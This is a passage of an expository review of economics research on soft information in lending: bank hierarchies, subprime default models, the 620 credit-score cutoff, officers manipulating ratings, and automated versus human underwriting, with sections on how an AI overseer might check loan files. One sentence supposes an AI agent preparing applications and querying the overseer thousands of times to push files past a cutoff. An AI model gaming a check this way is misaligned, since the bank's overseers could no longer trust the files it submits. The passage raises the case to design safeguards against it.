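Liberti and Mian interpret both findings as effects of repeated contact. They compare the manager to an academic hiring committee, which may put more weight on a recommendation from a professor its members have often dealt with. A manager who has discussed dozens of companies with an officer learns whether the officer gives 5s generously and which faults he tends to overlook. The manager still cannot verify that a firm's directors are decisive, but he can judge the officer who says so. Working side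 by side may also make an officer feel he has a part in the decision and so give him a reason to gather better information. Liberti and Mian cannot separate these two effects using the files.

Liberti and Mian also could not show that discounting the grades led to worse loans. They found no systematic difference in later defaults between firms approved at high and low levels of the bank, but Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 makes defaults a poor measure of how well lenders at either level chose borrowers.

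### An Indian bank that added a layer of management

*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) has better evidence on results. Skrastins and Vig studied a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches between 1999 and 2006. If a branch's loans and deposits stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, the bank gave it a more senior head and an extra layer of management. A branch whose business shrank could lose a layer. The bank reorganised roughly 500 branches in this period.

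Skrastins and Vig studied first-time individual borrowers with loans below 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000. A junior manager could approve such a loan before and after a branch's upgrade, but after the upgrade a superior could overrule him. Skrastins and Vig used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in reorganised branches with the change over the same period in branches that were not reorganised.

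An extra layer reduced a branch's new lending by 9.9%, with 4.5% fewer new borrowers and an average loan that was 5.4% smaller. The share of lending that fell at least 60 days behind within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2%, and the return on loans fell by one point from 7%. When Skrastins and Vig compared only branches in the same district, the rise in late payment was smaller, at 0.9 points, but still clear.

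The spread of loan sizes also fell by about a tenth, as one would expect if the branch's staff knew less about borrowers. A lender who can't tell apart two borrowers with the same documents but different characters will give them the same loan.

The same reorganisation had the opposite effect on large loans. Before an upgrade, the branch had to post these applications to a regional or higher office, and a decision took about two months rather than ten days. Afterwards, the new branch head could decide them at the branch. The chance that a branch made any such loan in a given quarter rose by about a fifth, and the loans became less standardised. General trouble at growing branches is unlikely to explain both changes, because the same upgrade moved small loans further from the final decision-maker and large loans closer. The evidence from branches that lost a layer is weaker, because their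 lending did not clearly improve. Skrastins and Vig think this is because the bank was slow to move the surplus staff elsewhere.

These results seem to conflict with the idea that sharing a branch protects soft information. The new manager in India worked in the same building as the junior one, yet small loans got worse and had not improved a year later. Replacing a branch manager without adding a layer had no such effect, so the new boss's unfamiliarity was not the cause. The borrowers were very different from Argentina's large companies, which may explain the conflict. Or the new manager's power to overrule may have done the harm by discouraging junior managers, as Stein's model predicts. Skrastins and Vig do not try to decide between explanations.

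They also found that an added layer did less damage in states with more bribery, and none in the most corrupt states. In a survey by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, the share of people who had paid a bribe for banking services ranged from 1.2% in West Bengal to 39.2% in Bihar. In the most corrupt states, the bank lost information but apparently gained about as much by restraining its own staff.

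### Scores that officers inflate and notes they do not write

A bank might hope to avoid these losses by codifying what its officers know before sending it to head office. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016), in *Hardening Soft Information*, examined how well this worked at a large European bank, using 550 loan applications from firms with turnover of €150 million to €1 billion.

A scoring model first rated each firm from 1 to 15 using its accounts and credit history. The officer could then change the rating in two ways. First, he had to answer a questionnaire on topics such as the firm's strategy and management, and the model converted his answers into points. He did not know the exact weights, but he could try different answers and see the resulting rating before he saved them. Nobody senior had to approve his answers. After that, he could propose an override and justify it in writing. A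 unit at headquarters had to approve any upgrade, and reviewers there could inspect his notes.

At branches further from headquarters, officers changed ratings through the questionnaire more often, and overrides were less common. The estimated chance of a questionnaire change rose from 21.5% at branches near headquarters (the 10th percentile of distance) to 47.6% at branches far from it (the 90th percentile), while the chance of an override fell from 24.2% to 4.9%. Most of the extra questionnaire changes favoured the firm, with the chance of an upgrade rising from 1.5% to 17%.

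Filomeni and colleagues conclude that remote officers inflated the answers nobody checked and avoided written arguments that could hurt their careers. Another comparison supports this conclusion. Among officers in distant branches, those who needed someone else's approval for a loan adjusted 57% of ratings through the questionnaire. Those who could approve the loan themselves, and so had less need to impress anyone, adjusted 29%. However, Filomeni and colleagues also cite a large American bank where remote officers wrote more detailed notes, provided that they had real authority over the loan.

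Managers discounted the hardened scores when they came from distant loan officers. Among firms with the same final rating, those whose officer was twice as far from the approver received roughly 14% to 20% less credit. A later summary of the paper by Filomeni and colleagues adds that the reduction was larger when the rating included favourable soft information. In the version that Filomeni and colleagues published in 2021, good ratings from distant branches also took longer to approve, while poor ones took less time. Managers seem to have doubted good ratings from distant branches and believed poor ones. That was sensible if remote officers were inflating their answers, but it also penalised firms whose good ratings were accurate.

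The bank may have given too little weight to the officers' written comments. Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues (2025), in *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, analysed the comments in what appear to be the same 550 files. They scored the comments by adding a point for each positive word, subtracting one for each negative word and dividing by the length of the text. Firms whose comments scored one standard deviation higher were about 30% less likely to default. Comments from distant branches predicted default at least as well as those from nearby branches, yet they had less influence on whether the bank approved a loan and how much it lent.

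It is less clear how much of this was soft information. Cerchiello and colleagues counted words such as "repayment", "doubled" and "litigation", which an officer might use when repeating information from the accounts or the public record. A word count cannot distinguish such a comment from a judgment that only the officer could make.

### What borrowers lost, and who else would lend to them

Small borrowers have the most to lose when a bank stops using soft information, because they often have little else to offer. Liberti and Mian cite work by Allen Berger and co-authors (2005) showing that small banks with flatter organisations are better at lending that depends on a relationship with the borrower. Berger's team used a bank's size as a stand-in for its structure, but Skrastins and Vig point out that banks of different sizes may also differ in other ways. Their own study instead examines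 changes in the hierarchy within a single bank.

In their review of earlier research, Filomeni and colleagues report that Japanese banks that merged or became more complex also relied less on soft information. They cite studies finding that firms in regions dominated by banks with faraway headquarters have less access to credit, find it harder to keep a long relationship with a bank, and innovate less. However, distant banks may dominate places that were already struggling, which could explain these regional differences.

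When one bank refuses a loan, however, another lender may make it. In the Indian study, Skrastins and Vig repeated their analysis for branches with no other bank within 8 to 10 kilometres. Late payments at these branches still rose by 1.1 percentage points after an upgrade, but total new lending did not fall. They ran the test to show that borrowers switching banks could not explain the decline in loan quality. The result also suggests that some of the fall in lending elsewhere came from borrowers who found another bank, although the estimate is too imprecise to show how many.

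Distant banks have also closed part of the gap themselves by adopting credit scoring. Filomeni and colleagues cite evidence that American banks lent more to small businesses far from headquarters once they used it. In another American study they cite, distance between lender and borrower made default more likely, but scoring largely removed the effect. Scoring helps borrowers whose records are good enough to score. A business owner who depends on her loan officer's opinion still needs a lender that will consider it, and Skrastins and Vig doubt that new lenders will always arrive quickly to serve such borrowers.

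The full cost to the banks is also uncertain. In India, the gain in large loans made up for the fall in lending to small borrowers, but not for the worse repayment. But upgrades freed regional offices for other work. The bank as a whole became more profitable and opened branches in 43 districts where it had not operated before, though Skrastins and Vig cannot tell whether the reorganisation caused this.

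### An AI overseer as a distant manager

An AI overseer at head office would share most of the distant manager's disadvantages, because it would never have visited the hardware shop or worked beside the loan officer.

But an AI overseer could compare every grade and comment the officer has written with what later happened to the borrowers. It might find that borrowers he grades 5 default as often as those a colleague grades 4. This is part of what a manager in the same branch learns from years of contact. It would take a lot of data, though. An officer at the Argentine bank looked after 20 to 25 companies, so if 4% of them defaulted each year, he would see about one default a year.

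A bank could also record officers' meetings with borrowers, so the AI could hear the shop owner explain why she paid her wholesaler out of her savings. But the recordings would not include the eight years of earlier conversations, and people may speak less freely when they know head office is listening.

Officers would adapt to the AI as well. The European bank's officers inflated their answers on the questionnaire that nobody checked and wrote little where headquarters could inspect their notes. An AI could check the questionnaires too, by asking for the evidence behind each answer, but closer inspection might make officers even more cautious. If the AI rewarded a positive tone, they would learn to use one, and the tone of their comments might stop predicting defaults.

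If the power to overrule is what harmed small loans in India, a bank could limit the damage by letting the AI question officers and flag cases everywhere, but reject loans only where bribery or favouritism is the greater danger.

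## Subprime mortgages and altered loan applications: relying on the record alone

The distant managers in Argentina and India worked for the same bank as the loan officers they oversaw. In the American mortgage market of the early 2000s, the people who stood to lose from a bad loan often had no connection with the lender. Lenders sold their mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities, a process called securitization, and the investors who bought the securities took the loss if borrowers defaulted. In the subprime market, which served people with recent credit problems, lenders sold about 30% of new loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

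The investors relied on a few recorded facts, including the borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio. A FICO score summarizes credit history, usually falls between 500 and 800, and does not account for income or assets. The loan-to-value ratio is the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's price. Statistical models used these facts to estimate the probability of default, and in 2007 the estimates proved far too low. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that lenders who sold their loans had stopped paying attention to anything the buyers could not see.

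### Two towns with the same credit scores

An invented example shows how this can ruin a model. In each of two towns, Northton and Southton, 1,000 people with a credit score of 600 apply for a mortgage. In each town, 800 of them have steady finances, and 5% of those 800 would default. The other 200 have shaky finances that the score does not reflect, and 40% of them would default.

In Northton, loan officers interview everyone and turn away 150 of the 200 shaky applicants. The bank makes 850 loans and 60 of them default, or about 7%. In Southton nobody holds interviews. The bank lends to all 1,000 applicants and 120 of them default, or 12%.

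A model trained on Northton's loans will estimate a default risk of about 7% for a score of 600. If a bank uses the model in Southton, it will expect about 71 defaults and get 120, even though every score is accurate and the statistics are sound. A million more loans from Northton would only make the 7% more precise, because the data don't record the interviews that kept the rate down.

The model is much more accurate for stronger applicants. If only 20 in every 1,000 people with a score of 750 have shaky finances, and Northton's officers turn away 15 of them, the default rate is 5.2% in Northton and 5.7% in Southton. The model's errors are largest for the borrowers for whom an interview would have mattered most.

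### Why a lender that sells its loans stops interviewing

In the model in Rajan and colleagues' 2009 draft, the lender gets hard information about each applicant for free and can pay to gather soft information, such as whether the applicant may soon lose her job or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. The lender then sells each loan with a fixed probability. Buyers see only the hard information and the interest rate.

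A lender that keeps its loans gains by turning away borrowers who would default. If it sells the loans, the price depends only on what buyers can observe, so the lender just loses a sale by turning such a borrower away. Rajan and colleagues prove that the lender gathers soft information if the chance of selling is low enough, and relies entirely on hard information if the chance is high enough.

Suppose interviews cost the Northton bank $300 per applicant and would save it $1,000 per applicant if it kept all its loans. The interviews pay for themselves only if the bank expects to keep more than 30% of its loans.

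Investors in the model expect careless lending and pay less for the loans. The lower price doesn't lead lenders to resume interviewing borrowers, because a lender that did so could not prove to investors what it had learned. Stein's loan officer in Little Rock had the same difficulty with his head office.

### How far the default models were off

Rajan and colleagues tested this account on about 2.9 million subprime loans for home purchases, made between 1997 and 2006 and later securitized. A lender that knows something about a borrower beyond her credit score should charge her more or less than others with that score. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but 50% by 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also moved closer together, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores.

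This pattern helps rule out another explanation, that lenders knowingly accepted riskier borrowers because selling loans gave them cheaper funds. A lender that knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, so interest rates would have varied more.

To test the default models, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, to loans made from 1997 to 2000. Lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans in those years. The formula used the borrower's credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. Rajan and colleagues then used the same formula, without refitting it, to predict which later loans would default within two years.

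| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

On paper, borrowers were becoming safer. The average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2004, and the predicted default rate halved.

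The errors were largest for people with low scores who borrowed most of the price of their home. Among loans made in 2006, a score 70 points lower went with a shortfall about 8 points larger. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year using all earlier loans, the shortfall for 2006 was 20.1 points for "low-documentation" borrowers, who gave no proof of income, and 9.8 points for borrowers who proved their income and assets. There was no such gap for loans made in 2001 and 2002, although lenders were already selling many more loans by then.

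Falling house prices account for much of the failure in the last two years. For loans made in 2006, refitting the model each year cut the overall shortfall from 25.5 points to 15.1. Adding the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known, cut it to 6.1. Adjusting for house prices made little difference for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. Rajan and colleagues also fitted the model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on those made in 1999, when lenders still kept most of their loans. The prediction was within one point of the actual rate.

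The rating agencies seem to have adjusted for the change too late. Rajan and colleagues found almost no relationship between how badly the model failed on a pool of loans and the size of the cushion that protected the pool's top-rated securities against losses. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) offers a rival explanation. The study covered mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Logistic regression and machine learning both did badly at predicting how later loans would perform, even for loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think this is because the facts on an application do not have a stable relationship with later changes in house prices and borrowers' finances.

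The failure of a default model is therefore weak evidence that lenders have stopped examining their borrowers. Rajan and colleagues have a stronger case because interest rates also converged and the model's errors were largest where soft information should matter most. But they had no figures on how much each lender sold, so they could only compare years, and much else in the housing market changed between 1997 and 2006.

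The two explanations also differ on whether more data would help. Rajan and colleagues warn that data from a longer period may make predictions worse by mixing times when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable, but had little effect on the stability of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

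### The credit-score cutoff at 620

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compares borrowers with almost identical credit scores instead of comparing different years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had advised lenders to be cautious about scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather than 619. Those two borrowers are otherwise much alike, so if loans just above the cutoff turn out worse, it is probably because lenders examined those borrowers less carefully.

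In a sample of more than a million loans made from 2001 to 2006, investors held about twice as many low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans above the cutoff were more likely to default within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point against an average of about 5%, even though they should have been slightly safer. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios were the same on both sides. The number of fully documented loans doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but their default rate did not change there. One would expect this difference if lenders were neglecting soft information, since an interview adds less when a loan is fully documented.

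Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), object that Keys and colleagues' main database contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether the share of loans sold rose at 620, which the argument depends on. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also covered loans lenders had kept. They found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at both 620 and 660, but the share sold did not.

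They offer a simpler explanation. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to examine applicants with credit scores below 620 more closely, and the rule spread through the software lenders used to process applications. If so, lenders took less care above 620 because of the rule, whether or not they meant to sell the loan.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, a separate market and the only one of the two that used the 620 rule. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then used data on both sold and bank-held loans in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, and report that securitization affected the screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

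Bubb and Kaufman answer that the markets overlapped, because at least 18% of the loans in their main sample from 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The cutoff also remained in use in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. They object to studying low-documentation loans separately, because the amount of proof a lender asks for is part of how carefully it screens.

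The two sides also disagree about a natural experiment. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that, according to Keys and colleagues, made loans hard to sell until the states amended the laws. The difference in defaults at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were in force and came back afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, and find no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

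These objections cast doubt on using the 620 cutoff to measure the effect of securitization. But both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers just above the cutoff less carefully than those just below it, and that borrowers just above it defaulted more often. Among people who got loans, a score of 621 had come to indicate more risk than a score of 619, because lenders had checked the borrower with 619 more carefully. FICO still calculated the score in the same way, but lenders had changed what it implied about risk by using it to decide whom to investigate.

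A bank could create the same problem with an AI overseer that approves high-scoring files immediately and sends the rest to a person. Approved loans just above the threshold could then turn out worse than those just below it.

### Officers who changed the figures

In these accounts the scores were accurate, but the lender's level of care changed. A loan file can also contain figures altered to get the loan approved. Inderst argues in a theoretical model that credit scoring lets a bank reward its officers strongly for new business without compromising the quality of loan approval, which might suggest that hard information prevents such alterations.

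Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found otherwise in almost 250,000 retail loan applications. Loan officers earned more if they made more loans, and a model rated each application using only hard information. If the rating fell short of the required cutoff, the officer could change the entries and run the model again.

An earlier draft by Berg, Puri and Rocholl describes two tests for manipulation. One compared applications on either side of the cutoff, and the other examined what officers did when the cutoff moved. In both, officers used repeated trials to get applications past the cutoff. Applications that took more trials were also more likely to end in default, which is hard to explain if the officers were only correcting innocent mistakes, such as typing errors.

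The European bank that Filomeni and colleagues studied had a similar problem with its questionnaire, but those answers were matters of opinion. An income figure is hard information, though it can still be false. Someone has to check it against a payslip, and an officer who earns more by approving the loan has little reason to do so.

In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. The share of applications that became loans rose by 31%, the size of the loans by 15%, and the default rate by 28%. If the number of applications stayed the same, these figures imply about 68% more defaulted loans.

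Officers on volume pay also had more influence over which loans the company approved, yet their recommendations contained no more information than before. Loans made at the end of the month were more likely to be bad. An overseer that learned to trust the recommendations of salaried officers would therefore trust them too much after the officers' pay changed.

### Checks for an AI overseer that reads only files

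Suppose a bank trains an AI overseer on ten years of loans that officers made after visiting each borrower. Once the AI takes over the decision, the officers may stop visiting, as Stein's model predicts. The new files would look like the old ones and every entry could be correct, but the default rates the AI had learned would be too low. Comparing the entries with payslips would not reveal the problem, so someone still has to gather the information that officers used to collect.

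The bank could send staff to visit a random sample of borrowers after the AI approves their loans but before the bank pays out. Suppose the visitors in the invented towns can recognise three-quarters of the borrowers with shaky finances. Of every 100 approved borrowers with a score of 600, they would find about 15 in Southton but only about 4 in Northton, where officers had already turned away most applicants with shaky finances. If Northton's officers stopped interviewing, the bank would find out within weeks, whereas the defaults might take two years to appear. The sample has to be random because an AI choosing whom to visit would rely on the same misleading files it used to approve the loans.

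Rajan and colleagues' work on interest rates suggests a cheaper warning sign. The bank could track how well the hard information in each file predicts the officer's recommendation. If the prediction becomes almost perfect, the officers are probably adding little information of their own. A better credit score could have the same effect, so this would not be proof, but the bank could use it to decide where to send more visitors.

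Lenders also screen more carefully if they share the losses. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, required lenders, or the firms that securitize their mortgages, to keep a 5% stake in the loans. In the invented example, an interview costs the lender $300, but a 5% stake would make it worth only $50 to the lender. A larger stake would work better but leave the lender less money for new loans.

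Buyers had other safeguards, including audits and clauses that made lenders buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale. Bubb and Kaufman take the spread of the 620 and 660 cutoffs as evidence that large buyers could to some extent control how lenders screened. Buyers may have been able to control which applicants got a closer look, but it is harder for a distant buyer to tell how well the lender carried out that review.

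A bank can check for altered figures by comparing a random sample of applications with payslips, tax returns and other original documents, preferably obtained directly from whoever issued them. It can also store every version of an application. Berg and colleagues' results suggest that the number of trials helps predict default, and an overseer that receives only the final version can't see that number. Hiding the rating until the officer has submitted the figures would also make manipulation harder, although experienced officers may learn roughly which figures will pass.

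Such limits would matter more if an AI agent prepared the applications, because an agent that could query the overseer freely might try thousands of versions, while an officer may try only a few. A cluster of applications just above the cutoff would be one sign of this but not proof, because the number of loans also jumped at 620 without any evidence that borrowers or lenders had altered the scores.

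Rotating loan officers can discourage them from leaving out bad news they know. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that routinely reassigned its officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower reported more accurately and included more bad news, because their careers would suffer more if a successor exposed a problem than if they reported it themselves. Rotation works this way only if the successor investigates the borrower afresh, because the old file won't show what the predecessor left out.

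## Automated underwriting against human underwriting

Loan officers who alter figures or chase loan volume can cost a bank more than their knowledge of borrowers is worth. An American car lender tested whether it could do without loan officers, and Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the loans improved when a machine made the decisions.

### A car lender's experiment

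The lender buys loans from car dealers. Once a customer has picked a car, the dealer sends her application to several lenders, which compete to offer terms. Most of these borrowers were risky. They paid about 19% interest on average, and almost a quarter defaulted.

From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or an automated system, which assessed the applicant and set the terms. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans, split roughly equally between the two. Dealers and borrowers did not know about the experiment. The human underwriters used guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers. The automated system put the risk factors into a regression-based equation, which is simple technology by today's standards.

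Human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested. Machine-underwritten loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine charged 0.44 points more interest, yet its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative decrease of 6.8%. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their remaining payments. The gain was similar (2.5 points) among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

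The two groups defaulted equally often in the first 18 months, and their default rates diverged only after that. A lender that compared them after a year would have seen no difference in defaults.

The machine's lead was widest among the riskiest borrowers, as the table shows.

| Machine's lead in profit (percentage points) | High debt for their income | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
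| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Jansen and colleagues say people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, though by these figures the machine was still somewhat ahead. They also measured each loan's complexity, defined as the likely size of the error that a default-prediction model trained on earlier loans would make on it. The machine's lead also grew with complexity. This is a problem for defenders of human judgment, who usually expect it to help most when the data give no clear answer.

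### Loans just under the 125% threshold

An agency problem seems to explain part of the gap. According to Indarte's (2021) conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, the lender paid its underwriters an average of about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. Underwriters therefore gained from winning a dealer's business, and the surest way to win it was to offer a low interest rate.

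The lender tried to limit this. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. But the underwriter could still make a generous offer at exactly 125%.

Human underwriters made a disproportionate number of loans just below the threshold, and those borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies. Jansen and colleagues found that, among human-underwritten loans between 122.5% and 127.5%, those just below the threshold were 6.5 points more likely to default within three years than the rest. The machine's loans showed no such increase. They were more profitable than the human-underwritten loans by 7.5 points just below the threshold, compared with 2.3 points elsewhere in the range.

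Recorded car values were no more inflated at the threshold than near it, so the underwriters do not seem to have cheated by overstating them, and they obeyed the rule while defeating its purpose. An AI that checked each file against written policy, like the Erste Bank prototype, would have passed these loans. It could have found the problem only by looking at many loans together.

Indarte suggests that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the wide gap on risky loans might come from how underwriters are paid rather than from difficulty weighing many facts at once. A bank could fix a pay problem without replacing its underwriters. Indarte proposes checking whether the clustering below 125% is worse among complex loans.

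### What the human underwriters could see

The experiment is informative about soft information only if the human underwriters had some. According to a 2020 draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine*, they looked at credit scores, income, employment, time at the current address, past bankruptcies and the details of the car. They also dealt directly with dealers, who sometimes passed on extra information that helped a borrower get credit. The draft describes no contact between underwriters and borrowers.

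Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, reports that credit analysts at American car lenders work from the application and the credit report, which appears to be normal in the industry. They may contact the dealer if something is missing or inconsistent.

The dealer, not the underwriter, had met the customer, and the dealer wanted to sell a car. Any soft information that reached the underwriter was therefore second-hand and probably slanted in the borrower's favour, so the machine may even have done better without it.

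The experiment mostly compares how a machine and people judge the same record. It is strong evidence that a machine can judge such a record better than people can, and that commissions don't sway its decisions, but weak evidence about how it would compare with the loan officer in the hardware shop example, who has known the owner for eight years. It also doesn't show what happened to sound borrowers with weak files, since the data contain no rejected applications. Indarte asks whether algorithms would do worse where soft information matters more, such as in small-business lending.

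### Splitting a loan officer's decision in two

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) studies a Chinese company that made more than 30,000 loans to small businesses between 2011 and 2015, averaging about $8,000 each. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so loan officers mainly decided how much to lend. The company assigned applications to officers at random.

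The officers worked at headquarters and did not visit borrowers. They saw 70 recorded facts about each applicant, from age to bank statements, and field staff's photographs of the borrower and the business. They could also telephone the borrower, relatives or co-workers, and did so in about half of cases. Liu counts the photographs and calls as soft information because officers could interpret them differently.

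Liu trained one machine-learning model to predict repayment from the recorded facts. A separate model for each officer learned to imitate how that officer turned the same facts into a loan size. The difference between the officer's actual decision and the imitation is the remainder, which Liu uses to measure soft information:

remainder = actual loan − loan the imitation model predicts from the recorded facts.

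Suppose an officer usually lends 50,000 yuan to applicants with a certain kind of file but lends one of them 60,000. The remainder is the extra 10,000 yuan, which the officer may have added because a telephone call went well.

To test the repayment model, Liu simulated giving each month's largest loans to the borrowers the model rated safest. The simulation kept the loan sizes that officers had granted and gave no borrower more than he or she had requested. On loans not used in training, the lender's profit would have risen from 15.6% to 21.5% of the amount lent. From the sixth month on, the model also did better than the officers when Liu trained it only on data from earlier months.

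Officers used between 25 and 56 of the 205 variables that the recorded facts could be broken into, while 147 were useful in the model. Officers also tended to add up factors separately, so they missed combinations, such as education mattering more in one industry than another. A plain linear regression had the same weakness and would have earned 13.5%, less than the officers did, so replacing people with a model does not always improve results.

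However, the officers' remainders were useful. A remainder at the 75th percentile was associated with a 1.5% higher profit rate than one at the 25th. Officers whose remainders varied more also had fewer defaults and higher profits, as one would expect if they were responding to real differences between borrowers.

A remainder contains more than soft information. Liu accepts that it includes noise such as the officer's mood, and it could also include recorded facts that the officer used in a way the imitation model failed to copy. The remainder also omits some soft information. If officers always ask about a sudden fall in cash flow, the imitation model may attribute part of what they learn to the cash-flow figure itself.

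So the officers had useful information that the model lacked, but they lost more by misreading the recorded facts than they gained from this extra information. Liu also trained a model on the loans of the officers who were best at acquiring soft information, and it did better than either the officers or the original model. In a randomized experiment that Liu cites, lenders got better results when people could adjust a machine's credit score.

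When an applicant's accounts contained an extremely bad figure, officers were 28% more likely to rank the applicant differently from the model, and they generally lent too little. But they also spent 13% more time on these applicants, and the remainders varied 40% more and predicted repayment better. Liu concludes that a striking figure biases officers' reading of the accounts but also prompts them to find out more.

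An AI overseer that sees only the final amount cannot separate these effects. A small loan might mean the officer overreacted to the cash-flow figure, or the borrower explained it badly over the phone. A bank could ask officers to enter one amount before the call and another after it. The overseer could then use the model to correct the first amount, and separately judge whether the officer's changes after the call tended to improve results.

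Like the model trained on Northton's loans, Liu's model learned only from borrowers whom officers had already approved, and the company approved fewer than half of its applicants. The model's predictions could become too optimistic if officers stopped making calls.

### When discretion carries bias

An officer may also depart from the recorded facts because of prejudice. Butler, Mayer and Weston (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, found that minority borrowers in the United States paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers but defaulted less. If lenders had been responding to real signs of risk outside the record, those borrowers should have defaulted more. Butler and colleagues therefore interpret the difference as racial bias, and estimate that bias also prevents 80,000 loans to minority borrowers each year.

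Howell and co-authors (2024) studied automation and racial disparities in American small-business lending. Khoei cites their work as evidence that automation reduces discrimination in credit decisions, but Indarte points to other research in which algorithmic lending made racial disparities worse.

Bias does not obviously explain why human underwriters did worse in the car-loan experiment. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's profit advantage did not depend on the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealer's postal area. This is only indirect evidence, because a borrower may differ from the people who work near the dealer.

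An officer can also have both knowledge and bias. His remainders might predict repayment well overall but be wrong for one group, and an overseer that checked only his average results would miss the problem. It would need to check, separately for each group, whether borrowers repaid less often when he had treated them more harshly than the model would have.

Outside pressure can reduce bias while people still make the decisions. Butler and colleagues report that a US anti-discrimination enforcement policy, in effect from 2013 to 2018, cut unexplained racial differences in interest rates by 60%.

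### Car loans in the COVID-19 pandemic

The car-loan experiment took place in fairly stable economic conditions. Khoei examined what happened when conditions changed suddenly, using new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Some lenders had automated almost all their decisions, while others still had people review many applications.

Those lenders did not assign applications at random. But at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores. It rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720 at Nissan, and by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700 at Volkswagen. Khoei compared about 180,000 loans to borrowers within 20 points of these cutoffs, before and after the pandemic began. Borrowers on either side of a cutoff were otherwise similar, so a change in the gap between their default rates would suggest that the method of decision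 affected defaults.

Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans defaulted at similar rates. Afterwards, by Khoei's estimate, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year than human-underwritten loans, and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years. The automated loans were also larger and longer relative to the others. Khoei argues that human underwriters had tightened their standards because they expected layoffs and knew that government support had temporarily raised credit scores, while the models' standards stayed the same.

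The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, so an effect of 14.3 percentage points cannot describe a typical borrower. It applies only to borrowers whose score determined whether a person or a machine decided. In the combined sample, crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automation by about 8.5 points. The method scales up the difference in defaults to allow for this, which also magnifies any error in that difference more than tenfold.

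Khoei also compared whole lenders. After the pandemic began, loans from fully automated lenders became 2.6 percentage points more likely to default within three years than loans from lenders that used both methods. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. The two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways, but this estimate is smaller and easier to believe than the earlier one, and points in the same direction.

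The explanation is less secure. Khoei did not observe what the analysts were thinking, and interest rates on automated loans rose, which could have caused some defaults. An earlier draft of *When Models Fail*, from July 2025, found that automated decisions had been better before the pandemic and that loan terms had not changed after it began. The September version found no advantage before the pandemic and clear changes in terms, so these findings seem to depend on how Khoei did the analysis.

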